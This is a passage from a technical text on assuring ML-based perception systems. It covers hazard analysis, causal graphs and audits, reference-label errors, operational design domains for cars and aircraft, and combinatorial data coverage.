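The sources affect one another. If the concept is vague, developers collect the wrong scenes and annotators disagree more. The list has no separate entry for the recording rule or for curation. Both would come under coverage, where they are easy to overlook.

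Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a more detailed search method, comes from the chemical industry. Experts divide a plant into parts, list each part's parameters, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". They then ask what each combination could mean and what harm could follow. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision.

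The analysis follows the light from its sources through the air to the objects, then through the lens to the sensor electronics and the algorithm. It covers seven locations with 52 parameters, and pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. For example, "exposure" with "less" means a shorter exposure time than expected, so the sensor captures less light and details vanish. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts worked on the analysis for a year. The published checklist has 947 entries.

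As a trial, six experts applied the list to stereo vision, which computes distances from the images of two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant and looked for them in three public test sets. KITTI, a set of street scenes, contained the most, but only 76, or about a quarter. All three sets lacked many effects of the air, several light sources and the sensor.

Zendel and colleagues then ran six stereo algorithms and compared the error rate inside the areas the experts had marked as hazardous with the error rate over the whole image. The rate was higher in the marked areas in all 18 comparisons, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Randomly placed boxes of the same size gave about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference.

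The KITTI results were erratic because of the reference data. The true distances had been measured with a laser scanner, and reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces are difficult for lasers as well as cameras. The measurements covered 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the hazardous areas, so the reference data were sparsest where the algorithms had the most difficulty.

The trial shows that entries on the list describe real difficulties, but it cannot show that the list is complete. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) uses the list to plan new datasets and find gaps in existing ones.

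### A causal graph that data can contradict

A checklist treats hazards one at a time, but darkness lengthens the exposure, and a long exposure blurs the image. A causal graph represents such connections as arrows from cause to effect. Here is a small one for the pedestrian detector's camera:

time of day → light → exposure time → motion blur → image

One more arrow runs from light straight to the image, because a dark scene also gives a noisier picture.

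Every missing arrow is an assumption. There is none from time of day to exposure time, so the hour can influence the exposure only through the light. According to the arrows, the joint probability of the three is p(time) · p(light | time) · p(exposure | light). Dividing by p(time) · p(light | time) leaves

p(exposure | light, time) = p(exposure | light)

If the graph is right, exposure times should not differ between morning and evening among frames with the same light reading. A tester can check this by comparing morning and evening frames logged at, say, 50 lux. If the evening exposures are longer, the graph is wrong. Perhaps the camera software switches to a night mode at a fixed hour, in which case the graph needs an arrow from time of day to exposure time.

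The check requires a log of all frames, including those the recorder discarded. A recorder that saves every frame by day but only sharp ones after 8 p.m. would make evening exposures look shorter than they are. The light reading must also be accurate. Otherwise, the hour carries additional information about the true light, and the check will reject a correct graph.

The graph also implies that among frames with equal exposure times, blur does not depend on the time of day. This would probably be false in a real fleet, because cars drive faster on empty roads at night and their speed adds blur. A tester who checked would then learn that the graph is missing a factor.

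### Observing a factor and changing it

A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each factor, given its direct causes. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, use one to show how an engineer can draw the wrong conclusion from correct data. In their example, which has invented numbers, weather influences both the brightness of objects and the detector's miss rate, and brightness also influences the miss rate directly. The weather is sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%. Their probabilities give these miss rates:

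| Brightness | Among images that have this brightness | If every image had this brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Bright images have the lowest observed miss rate because most of them come from sunny weather, which is easy for the detector. The right-hand column removes this advantage by using the same mix of weather in every row. For high brightness, the calculation is

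P(miss | do(high)) = 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

where "do" means that someone sets the brightness, so that the weather no longer influences it. An engineer who relies on the observed rates and has the software brighten the images raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. These changes are small, but the observed rates would have led the engineer to make the detector worse.

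Gansch and colleagues also compare their networks with fault trees, a standard safety engineering tool. A fault tree combines the causes of a failure through AND and OR gates and requires the basic causes to be independent. The example is a car with two sensors, each with its own software. Small or hidden objects impair one sensor, while dense traffic and distance impair the other. Dense traffic also hides more objects, so it impairs both sensors, which a tree with independent causes cannot represent.

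In the network, dense traffic alone multiplies the probability that the combined system misses an object by 9.6, heavy occlusion alone by 4.0, and both together by 32.1. Eliminating occlusion everywhere would lower the miss probability by a factor of 1.97. Comparing scenes without occlusion to the average gives a factor of 2.49, which overestimates the effect because those scenes also tend to have less traffic. These numbers, too, are illustrative. Gansch and colleagues recommend that experts draw the graph and that the probabilities come from data, but they have not yet tried this on a real system.

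### Causal audits and their accuracy

Drenkow and colleagues estimate such effects for real neural networks. Applied to the pedestrian detector, their audit would work as follows.

1. Draw the graph and log every factor in it for each test image.
2. Choose a factor, such as exposure time, and use the graph to find out what else to hold constant. Here it is the light, which affects both the exposure and the noise in the image.
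3. Fit a statistical model that predicts, from exposure time and light, whether the detector finds the pedestrian.
4. For each image, keep the light as it was, predict the result for exposures of 5 and of 30 milliseconds, and average the differences over all images.

The average estimates the causal effect of increasing the exposure time from 5 ms to 30 ms, E[M | do(30 ms)] − E[M | do(5 ms)], where M is 1 for a detected pedestrian and 0 for a missed one. The tester needs no new pictures, but the existing ones must include both exposure times at similar light levels. If long exposures occur only in the dark, the tester has no data to support the prediction for a long exposure in daylight.

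Because public datasets lack camera settings, Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on simulated conditions. They generated ten random graphs, each with five kinds of image damage, such as blur, noise and low contrast. Within a graph, one kind of damage could influence the severity of another. For each graph, they damaged 50,000 photographs accordingly and ran three image classifiers on them. They controlled the damage, so they could also change each factor directly and measure its true effect. The method's estimates differed from the true effects by an average of 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the classifier.

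The usual robustness test, which applies one kind of damage at a time, gave very different results. Low contrast alone lowered the classifier ConvNeXt's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, but in one of the graphs it lowered accuracy by 28.9 points (the audit's estimate was 29.7). For the classifier ResNet50, scattered black and white pixels lowered accuracy by 29.1 points alone, but by only 7.0 in a graph with other kinds of damage.

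An average error of 0.8 points is small compared with effects of this size, but for a detector with a 1% miss rate, it would be nearly as large as the miss rate. An audit with this precision can identify the most harmful factors but cannot establish that a miss rate is low enough.

### Is the graph only its author's opinion?

An engineer has to draw the graph, and another might draw a different one. This is a fair objection to the starting point of the analysis, and Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a graph for a real application may be difficult.

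But the graph's author can be wrong. Logged data can show that an arrow was wrongly left out, as in the comparison of morning and evening exposures. They cannot always show which way an arrow points, because the chain from time of day to light to exposure time implies the same independence when all its arrows are reversed. In this case, engineers can rule out the reversed chain because a camera's exposure time does not affect daylight. They can also experiment, for instance by mounting two identical cameras side by side, giving them different exposure times and comparing the missed detections.

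A few wrong arrows may not matter much. Drenkow and colleagues repeated their audits with up to four arrows missing or added, in graphs that can have at most ten. Four missing arrows increased the average error by about 0.4 percentage points, and by 1.6 for one classifier in the worst graph. Four extra arrows increased the average error by less than 0.05 points, so an engineer who is unsure about an arrow should probably draw it.

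None of these tests left a factor out of the graph, although that mistake is more likely in practice. If nobody thought of ageing sensors, the graph does not contain them and no log would reveal the omission. The objection stands on this point. A checklist that nine people compiled makes such an omission less likely but does not rule it out.

Testers who don't draw a causal graph still make causal assumptions. If they brighten images because bright images have fewer misses, they assume that nothing else, such as the weather, affects both brightness and misses. If they use a fault tree, they assume that its basic causes are independent. Drawing a graph makes such assumptions visible, so colleagues can dispute a specific arrow.

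### Errors in the reference labels

A test counts a miss only if the pedestrian has a label, so label errors directly affect the measured miss rate. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people relabel the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. They split the question of whether a figure was a pedestrian into two, whether it was a real human and what it was doing, and put each question to at least 11 people. A figure's "soft label" is the share of "human" answers multiplied by the share of "standing or walking" answers, so shares of 90% and 80% give a soft label of 0.72.

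The number of label errors depends on which figures are counted. KITTI's own labels contain 896 pedestrians in these images. Penquitt and colleagues first counted only figures at least 25 pixels high, with a soft label of at least 0.8, outside the regions that KITTI marks as "don't care". Of these, 97 had no box and 109 had a badly fitting one, which they report as an error rate of 18%. When they counted every figure with a soft label of at least 0.5 anywhere in the image, 683 had no box and 179 had a badly fitting one, and the rate was 49%.

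The same group has since rechecked all object classes in four public datasets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), experts searched several hundred images from each for visible objects without a label:

| Dataset | Missing from the original labels | Missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
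| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figure is so high partly because the experts also counted objects in the "don't care" regions. Most of the missing objects are small, crowded or half hidden. If doubtful objects and those under 40 pixels high are excluded, the missing labels amount to only 2.4% of KITTI's original labels. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected 97 KITTI images and added 430 boxes. Of these, 425 were for cars, most of them hidden, distant or cut off by the edge of the picture. Datasets also differ widely. The number of labelled pedestrians rose from 4,487 to 7,381 in KITTI, but the number of labelled persons in Cityscapes rose by only about 1%.

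The new labels changed the detectors' scores. YOLOv8-L, which had trained on KITTI's original labels, had an average precision of 74.7% on those labels and 26.7% on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2% to 39.4% and overtook it. Penquitt and colleagues suspect that the detectors trained on KITTI are biased towards its original data. Such a detector has probably learned to ignore the kinds of objects that KITTI's annotators left out, which raises its score on the original labels.

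### When annotators and the detector overlook the same people

Suppose the test images show 10,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 100 of them, so the true miss rate is 1.0%. The annotators also miss 60 of those 100, because a dark figure behind a parked car is hard for both people and detectors to spot. The test then counts 40 misses among 9,940 labeled pedestrians, and the measured miss rate is 0.40%.

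If the annotators had omitted 60 people at random, fewer than one of them on average would have been among the 100 the detector missed, and the measured miss rate would have stayed at 1.0%. A label error rate of 0.6% can therefore have almost no effect on the measured miss rate, or it can remove more than half of the misses from the count. In general, if annotators omit a share q of the people the detector misses, and hardly anyone else, the measured miss rate is about (1 − q) times the true one.

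Annotators and detectors do sometimes fail on the same pedestrians. In the KITTI recheck, Penquitt and colleagues compared 330 pedestrians whose labels were missing or badly fitted with the output of two detectors. Even with their least confident boxes included, the detectors found only 186 and 260 of these people, missing 44% and 21% respectively.

Automatic labelling can increase the overlap. To save money, developers may let a large model propose the boxes and have annotators correct them, but if the model overlooks a person in the scene, that person gets no proposed box. Annotators also tend to accept what a system suggests. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a suggested class, the share of votes for it rose by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 6.1 points in Cityscapes, although there was no such effect in KITTI.

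Using a detector to search for missing labels has limits. Checking every Grounding DINO box that matched no label would have uncovered nearly all of KITTI's label errors, but fewer than 2% of those boxes pointed to one. Checking only the highest-confidence boxes made the work manageable and found 62% of the errors. In the pedestrian recheck, the quickest correction procedure asked 11 people a single question. It took 38 seconds per box and introduced more errors than it removed, while the full procedure took 125 seconds per box.

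A better check is to have people label a random sample of complete images from scratch, without seeing any model's output. They should also have evidence the detector lacked, such as a lidar scan or the video from a second later, when the car is closer. In the example, a sample with 1,000 pedestrians would contain about ten whom the detector missed, and the original labels would include only four of them.

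## Defining the operating conditions

A list of factors shows what can vary, but a safety claim also needs limits: how dark, how wet, how fast. The ODD states these limits. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard better known as ISO 34503, defines the ODD of an automated driving system as the specific conditions for which its developers designed it. Mathematically, an ODD is a set, and any combination of light, rain, speed and so on is either in it or not. Four related terms are easy to confuse with it:

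| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | The conditions the developers designed for | At night, only streets with working lamps |
| Operational domain | The conditions in some place or test, whether or not the system can handle them | A town where a third of the streets have no lamps |
| Operational distribution | How often each condition occurs in use | 30% of pedestrians appear at night |
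| Training distribution | How often each condition occurs in the training data | 5% of pedestrians appear at night |
| Scenario | A course of events under given conditions | On a lit street, a child runs out from behind a van |

An ODD in this sense contains no frequencies, so it cannot determine an error rate. In the earlier example, the miss rate in use was more than twice the rate in the test, even though an ODD that allows both day and night covers both the test and use equally. The training distribution doesn't determine the ODD either. Developers may decide that their detector has to work in snow before they have any images of snow, and then use that decision to choose what to record.

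ISO calls the conditions where the car is deployed the target operational domain. These conditions can extend beyond the ODD, as in the town with unlit streets, and ISO expects that in practice no ODD will cover all of them. The car must therefore detect when it is about to leave its ODD, and then stop or hand over to a driver.

A scenario adds behaviour to the conditions defined in the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD may allow children and parked vans, while the scenario specifies that a child starts running when the car is 20 metres away. Testers use the ODD to choose scenarios inside it, at its boundary and outside it.

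### How ISO 34503 divides the conditions

The standard has three top-level groups of operating conditions. Scenery is everything with a fixed location, such as road types, lane markings, junctions and signs. It includes lifting bridges, which move but stay in one place. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

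Each group branches into finer attributes, and including a branch includes everything below it. An ODD that lists "rain" without a limit therefore includes a cloudburst. If the system can handle only light rain, the developers have to write "less than 2.5 mm per hour". Limits may also depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a car may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only at 40 km/h in rain.

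Developers may add attributes that the standard lacks. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses part of the ISO taxonomy to describe driving scenes, but had to extend it to capture complex scenes in enough detail.

An ODD also needs a rule for conditions it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two such rules in OpenODD, a format from the standards body ASAM. In restrictive mode, anything unmentioned is outside the ODD, so a car may not drive in snow if its ODD does not mention snow. In permissive mode, anything unmentioned is inside the ODD, and the same car may drive in snow. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) proposes writing ODDs in a computer language so that software can check whether a test scenario stays within the ODD.

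Restrictive mode works only for attributes in the taxonomy, even though it looks like the safer choice. Every street has countless properties that no taxonomy contains, such as the colour of its front doors, and a rule that excluded every unlisted property would exclude every street.

### An ODD for the pedestrian detector

The ODD that Borg and colleagues published for SMIRK is only a few lines long. It requires an empty asphalt country road with clear lane markings, clear weather, headlights turned off, and sensors free of dirt. The pedestrian either stands still or moves at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions to keep a complete safety case feasible. They require the detector to perform as specified in every situation within the ODD, so each further condition they allowed would have required more evidence.

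A detector for real roads needs a broader ODD. The core of one might look like this (all numbers are invented):

| Group | Attribute | Inside the ODD | Distribution in use | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road | Paved, speed limit up to 70 km/h | 80% of pedestrians in towns | Map |
| Environment | Light | Daylight; at night, only streets with working lamps | 70% of pedestrians by day, 30% at night | Light sensor, map |
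| Environment | Rain | None, or less than 2.5 mm/h | 5% of pedestrians in rain | Rain sensor |
| Dynamic | Pedestrians | Upright, up to 15 km/h | 97% standing or walking | Labels |
| Dynamic | Own speed | Up to 70 km/h, in rain up to 40 km/h | 90% of driving below 50 km/h | Wheel sensors |
| Camera | Exposure time | Up to 10 ms | 85% of images below 5 ms | Camera log |

The last two columns, which record the distribution and the sensor, follow a proposal for aircraft in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Recording the distribution lets developers check the dataset against it. The sensor is included because it can introduce its own errors.

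The exposure limit comes from the blur calculation in the previous section. When the car turns at 20 degrees per second, a 10-millisecond exposure blurs the image by 3.5 pixels. If the camera needs 30 milliseconds on dimly lit streets, the car's ODD includes streets that the detector's ODD excludes. The engineers then have to fit a better camera, extend the detector's ODD by training and testing it on blurred images, or keep the car off those streets. They can find such a conflict only if they write down the limits for the car and the detector separately.

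### From the aircraft to the model

Aviation makes this separation explicit, though it uses the terms differently. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the conditions of the component that contains the model. It introduced the component level because a description of the whole system's conditions is not detailed enough to guide how training data is selected and prepared.

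*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) explains how to get from one level to the next. Engineers first describe the aircraft's operational domain using three kinds of parameters: environmental ones such as air temperature, operational ones such as altitude, and the health of the system, such as whether it must work with a failed sensor. They then assign each subsystem the part of the domain in which it must work, and do the same for the component and finally for the model. The component contains the model and the software that prepares its input and processes its output. The model's ODD is often smaller than the component's, but engineers may make it larger than the aircraft's domain to gain a safety margin.

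In Kaakai and colleagues' example, the aircraft's domain is its flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound). A machine-learned component assists during take-off, so it operates only in the low, slow part of the envelope, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The lower altitude limit is negative because some airfields, such as those by the Dead Sea, lie below sea level. Too few take-offs from these airfields have been recorded to train a model, so the engineers restrict the model to sea level and above. The component has to use another method for lower airfields.

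### Seven categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues sort the data a system may encounter by their position relative to an ODD. The take-off examples below refer to the component's ODD, and the pedestrian examples refer to the table above.

| Category | Definition | Take-off | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | An adult walks across a dry street at noon |
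| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.4 at sea level | The car drives at 70 km/h |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, inside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | The car drives at 70 km/h and the pedestrian runs at 15 km/h |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, but the combination is outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways | The car drives at 70 km/h in the heaviest permitted rain |
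| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.45 at 5,000 ft | A street without lamps at night |
| Inlier | Appears to be inside the ODD because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft | Rain of 20 mm/h, recorded as 2 mm/h |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but an additional parameter would have excluded it | A take-off in unusually warm air | Low sun shining straight into the camera |

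Kaakai and colleagues' formal definition of a corner case requires only one parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case. Their examples and later explanation use two or more, as the table does.

A data point's category depends on whether it is judged against the component's ODD or the model's. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is a feasible corner case for the component, which has to handle it, but an outlier for the model, which must never receive it. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an ordinary point for the component but an edge case for the model, whose ODD ends there. The model's test set therefore needs many take-offs at sea level, even though they are ordinary for the aircraft.

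Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the engineers designed the component only for other aircraft, these take-offs are outliers and the component should reject them. Otherwise, a requirement is missing, and the component's ODD should have extended to Mach 0.5. Engineers cannot determine which is true from the data, because it depends on the aircraft's intended use. Raising the limit would not improve the model, which has never trained on take-offs between Mach 0.4 and 0.5. The pedestrian detector's limit of 15 km/h has the same weakness, since a teenager sprinting for a bus runs faster than that.

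Novelty is the reverse error, in which the ODD includes something it should have excluded. In the example, the engineers described take-off by altitude and Mach number alone. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model therefore treats a take-off that belongs at Mach 0.3 as an ordinary one at Mach 0.225. These numbers greatly exaggerate the effect. The speed of sound grows with the square root of absolute temperature, so this drop would require air at about 190 °C instead of the usual −13 °C at 14,000 feet. At 20 °C, the Mach number would fall only to about 0.28. The example still shows how an input can be wrong for the situation while both its values are within their limits.

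These categories are meant to become standard terms in aviation through ED-324, a draft that EUROCAE's WG 114 plans to publish by 31 December 2026.

### ODDs written by experts

Engineers usually write an operational design domain (ODD) before they collect data. In the process Werner and colleagues describe, engineers first derive a list of attributes from a plain account of who will use the system and how. They then refine the list using existing standards and advice from subject-matter experts. For each attribute, they decide whether it sets a physical limit or mainly affects how the data are distributed, as the behaviour of other aircraft does. Finally, experts check the result for errors and omissions.

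An ODD written in this way can include conditions that nobody has recorded yet and exclude those too dangerous to record. Its weak point is the relations between parameters. Experts can easily name the altitude limits, but they may not know which combinations of altitude, speed and climb rate occur in practice. They also make assumptions about what they leave out. In Werner and colleagues' format, an attribute missing from the ODD is assumed to have no effect on the system, and the developers have to verify this.

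### ODDs derived from data

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, computes the operational design domain (ODD) from records of conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

1. Represent each record as a point whose coordinates are the parameter values, such as altitude and speed. Merge near-duplicates and set some records aside for step 5.
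2. Give each remaining point i an affinity function aᵢ(x), which measures how close a new condition x is to it. The function equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. If u is the distance in units of the function's width, then aᵢ = exp(−u²/2).
3. Combine the affinities into a(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − aᵢ(x)), where the product runs over all points.
4. If some records are known to lie outside the ODD, narrow the functions that contribute most there until the combined affinity at each such record is below a chosen limit, for example 0.01.
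5. Compute the combined affinity of the records set aside, and choose a threshold that new valid records will miss with at most a chosen probability, such as 10%. A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches the threshold.

Suppose a new condition lies one width from each of two recorded points and far from all others. Its affinity to each point is 0.61, and the combined affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.85. At three widths from each, the combined affinity is only 0.02. But the affinities to many distant points can add up. A condition three widths from each of 100 points has a combined affinity of 0.67, so the region can extend farther outward where the data are dense. To limit this effect, Christensen and colleagues tie the widths to the typical gap between neighbouring points. With 1,000 points, no function is wider than about 2.6 such gaps.

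They tested the method on artificial ODDs of known shape and compared it with the convex hull, which is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. The table gives the intersection over union of the estimated and the true region, with the threshold fixed at 0.5:

| Shape of the true ODD | Kernel method | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate blobs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana | 0.775 | 0.338 |
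| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The hull includes the ring's entire hole, and does well on the ring only because the hole is small compared with the ring's total area. The kernel method's errors lie mostly in a thin layer along the boundaries. Its area under the precision-recall curve came within 0.016 of that of the best of several established methods for outlining data, so accuracy is not its main advantage. For certification, it matters more that the method always produces the same ODD from the same records, whatever their order.

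The method was much less reliable in a benchmark with five parameters and sparse data. With a threshold of 0.5 and the usual rule for setting the functions' widths, the intersection over union was at most 0.029. Narrower functions raised it to as much as 0.591. Choosing the threshold from held-out records kept the rate of wrongly excluded records on target. However, even the pedestrian detector's short ODD has six parameters, one more than the benchmark.

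### The aviation test and the missing data

Christensen and colleagues also applied the method to two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The vertical part advises pilots to climb or descend, and the horizontal part advises them to turn. Both receive numbers such as distance and relative speed, not images. The vertical part had 622,110 recorded points and the horizontal part 385,925. For each, the researchers generated a million test conditions, half spread evenly over slightly enlarged parameter ranges and half close to recorded points. They then compared the computed ODD with the known one.

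More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were valid, compared with 79% and 74% of all test conditions. However, the method accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The threshold was set to exclude 10% of valid records, but that rate applies to new records that arise in the same way as the old ones, and many of the valid test conditions were in regions that the recordings had never reached.

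In another experiment, the researchers removed all records from one region of the vertical part's data. The convex hull accepted 55% of held-out points from that region, while the kernel method accepted 4.2%. When the kernel method was given the region's points as examples of what lies outside, it accepted 0.55%.

An ODD computed from data cannot by itself show what the data lack. If a fleet has never driven on unlit roads at night, the method leaves those conditions out of the ODD, and the dataset then appears to cover the entire ODD. The method also keeps unsafe conditions in the ODD if they occur in the records. Christensen and colleagues state both limits and present their method as a supplement to expert judgment.

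Comparing the data-derived region with an expert's ODD reveals the gaps. If the experts include a condition that the region excludes, the developers have promised to handle that condition without having recorded anything similar. In the collision-avoidance test, the known ODD was used in place of an expert's, and the comparison showed how much was missing. The next section covers how to measure such gaps. Neither method can separate lit streets from unlit ones if the fleet never logged whether the street lamps were on, because both then have the same coordinates.

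Developers may still shrink the ODD to fit the data, as the engineers in the take-off example did for airfields below sea level. This is reasonable if the system can detect the limit and has an alternative. An aircraft can measure its altitude before take-off and use another method. A car that reaches the end of the street lighting at 70 km/h has to detect the change with its sensors and has only seconds to respond.

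### A runway dataset built to fit its ODD

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes LARD, a dataset that was developed together with its ODD. The model must find the runway in pictures from a camera in the nose of a landing aircraft. LARD consists of synthetic images and frames from YouTube videos of real landings.

The ODD began as a cone of permitted approaches. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to either side. It may turn or bank by up to 10 degrees and point its nose down by up to 8. At the far end, 5.6 kilometres out, these limits allow the aircraft to be 213 to 369 metres high and almost 400 metres to either side.

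Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the ODD in two rounds. First, they allowed only one runway in the approach cone, because a detector cannot tell which of two parallel runways the pilot wants. They also required the runway to be fully visible and to have the striped threshold marking that pilots call the piano. The second round came after they chose Google Earth Studio to generate the images. It could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the ODD to landings in clear daylight. They did not consider this restriction critical, and they no longer needed it after adding Microsoft Flight Simulator as a second source of images.

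Two of the limits contradict each other as written. The aiming point is 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, so an aircraft 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) from that point has already passed the runway's near corners, and a forward-facing camera cannot show the full runway. Each limit is plausible on its own, so an ODD needs to be checked as a whole.

A cone of flight paths does not yet specify which pictures to collect, so the researchers translated it into properties of the image. Camera geometry determines where the runway can appear in the picture and how large it can be. Domain experts contributed lists of visual features:

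- **Primary:** features a runway must have, such as its four-sided outline and main markings.
- **Secondary:** features that help but may be absent, such as tyre marks or a control tower.
- **Tertiary:** features that should make no difference, such as the colour of the surrounding fields.

For false alarms, they suggest adding features that rule out a runway, such as cars and a central divider on a motorway. Such lists can also help with unlisted parameters. If analysis shows that the trained model relies on the colour of the fields, the developers know that they have to vary this colour in the data, even though it was not in the flight-path ODD.

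The finished dataset includes airports from around the world, and the training positions fill the cone. The researchers also found weaknesses. Few images show the runway at large size, which could impair detection shortly before touchdown. In the real videos, the runway tends to appear towards the bottom right, probably because of where the cameras were mounted in the cockpits.

To check representativeness, the researchers compared the training set with the test set, which they assumed accurately represented the operational design domain. The two sets largely agreed, but they would also agree if both lacked the same kind of runway. The researchers left open whether the synthetic images are similar enough to real ones.

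### Same conditions, different result

A model may fail on only one of two images that match in every condition listed in the operational design domain (ODD). One such pair is weak evidence that the ODD lacks a parameter, because any detector with a miss rate above zero will produce some. Repeated failures on images that share an unlisted property suggest that the ODD should include that property.

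SMIRK missed the construction worker many times. The road, light and distances don't explain these misses, because they were the same for the other two test figures. The short ODD that Borg and colleagues published has no entry for clothing or build.

The figure's sex, the work clothes or something else could explain the misses, so it is not clear which parameter to add. Engineers can find out in a simulator by giving the man a business suit and the businesswoman work clothes, and rerunning the same scenarios.

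Once developers know the parameter, they have to decide whether to exclude the difficult values or collect data for them. They could design the take-off component not to operate in very warm air. But a car will encounter people in work clothes even if the ODD excludes them, so excluding them would make the specification consistent without protecting them. Borg and colleagues require the detector to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, so the only options are better training data or a different design.

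Kaakai and colleagues argue that a system may be unable to detect novelty in operation, because engineers would have listed any feature they could detect. This is convincing for a model that receives only altitude and Mach number, since neither value shows that the air is warm, but an image contains far more information than the parameters in an ODD. SMIRK's filter flagged the construction worker as unfamiliar, which caused the misses. However, the developers could notice this pattern only because one of the simulator's eight figures happened to be a construction worker.

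## Measuring whether the data cover the conditions

A dataset's coverage is the share of the ODD's conditions that appear in it. Coverage depends on which factors developers list and how they divide each factor into values. For the pedestrian detector, light might have the values "day" and "lit street at night", and rain the values "dry" and "up to 2.5 mm/h". Each combination of values is a cell, and the usual measures count a cell as covered if the dataset contains at least one image from it.

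No division of a continuous factor, such as rain intensity, into ranges is neutral. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800, guidance on AI safety in road vehicles, requires a well-defined coverage of the operating conditions but leaves the boundaries to other standards or to experts. If a team treats all permitted rain as one range, a single rainy image can cover it. If the team divides that rain into four ranges, it needs at least four images, and a dataset with only one would have lower coverage. Two coverage percentages are therefore comparable only if they use the same list of factors and the same ranges.

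Coverage also does not measure how often a condition occurs in use. EASA asks aviation developers for both completeness, which is coverage in this sense, and representativeness, which concerns how often conditions occur. As of August 2026, EASA had not said how to measure either one or how much is enough, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026).

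### Counting the combinations

Suppose an ODD has ten factors with four values each. No fleet will record all 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations, so testers lower the target to combinations of t factors at a time:

| Factors taken together (t) | Ways to choose the factors | Value combinations for each choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 45 | 16 | 720 |
| 3 | 120 | 64 | 7,680 |
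| 10 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset D is

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Dₜ is the set of t-value combinations that occur in the data, Uₜ is the set of all valid ones, and the bars mean "number of". With t = 1, this is single-factor coverage. The measure comes from software testing, where small values of t work well because most failures involve only a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains.

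Each image contains 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover all 720. This makes full pair coverage practical, but a dataset can therefore score 100% with very few images.

A smaller example shows what each level can miss. Its three factors are light (day or night), weather (dry or rain) and movement (walking or running), so there are six single values, 12 pairs and eight triples.

| Images in the dataset | Single values | Pairs | Triples |
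|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry, walking; night, rain, running | 6 of 6 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Day, dry, walking; night, rain, walking; day, rain, running; night, dry, running | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 |

The two-image dataset has full single-factor coverage but no image of a dry night. The four-image dataset contains every pair of conditions but no image of someone running through the rain at night. If the detector fails only when darkness, rain and fast movement coincide, a test set with 100% pair coverage can miss the fault.

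### Projection coverage and impossible combinations

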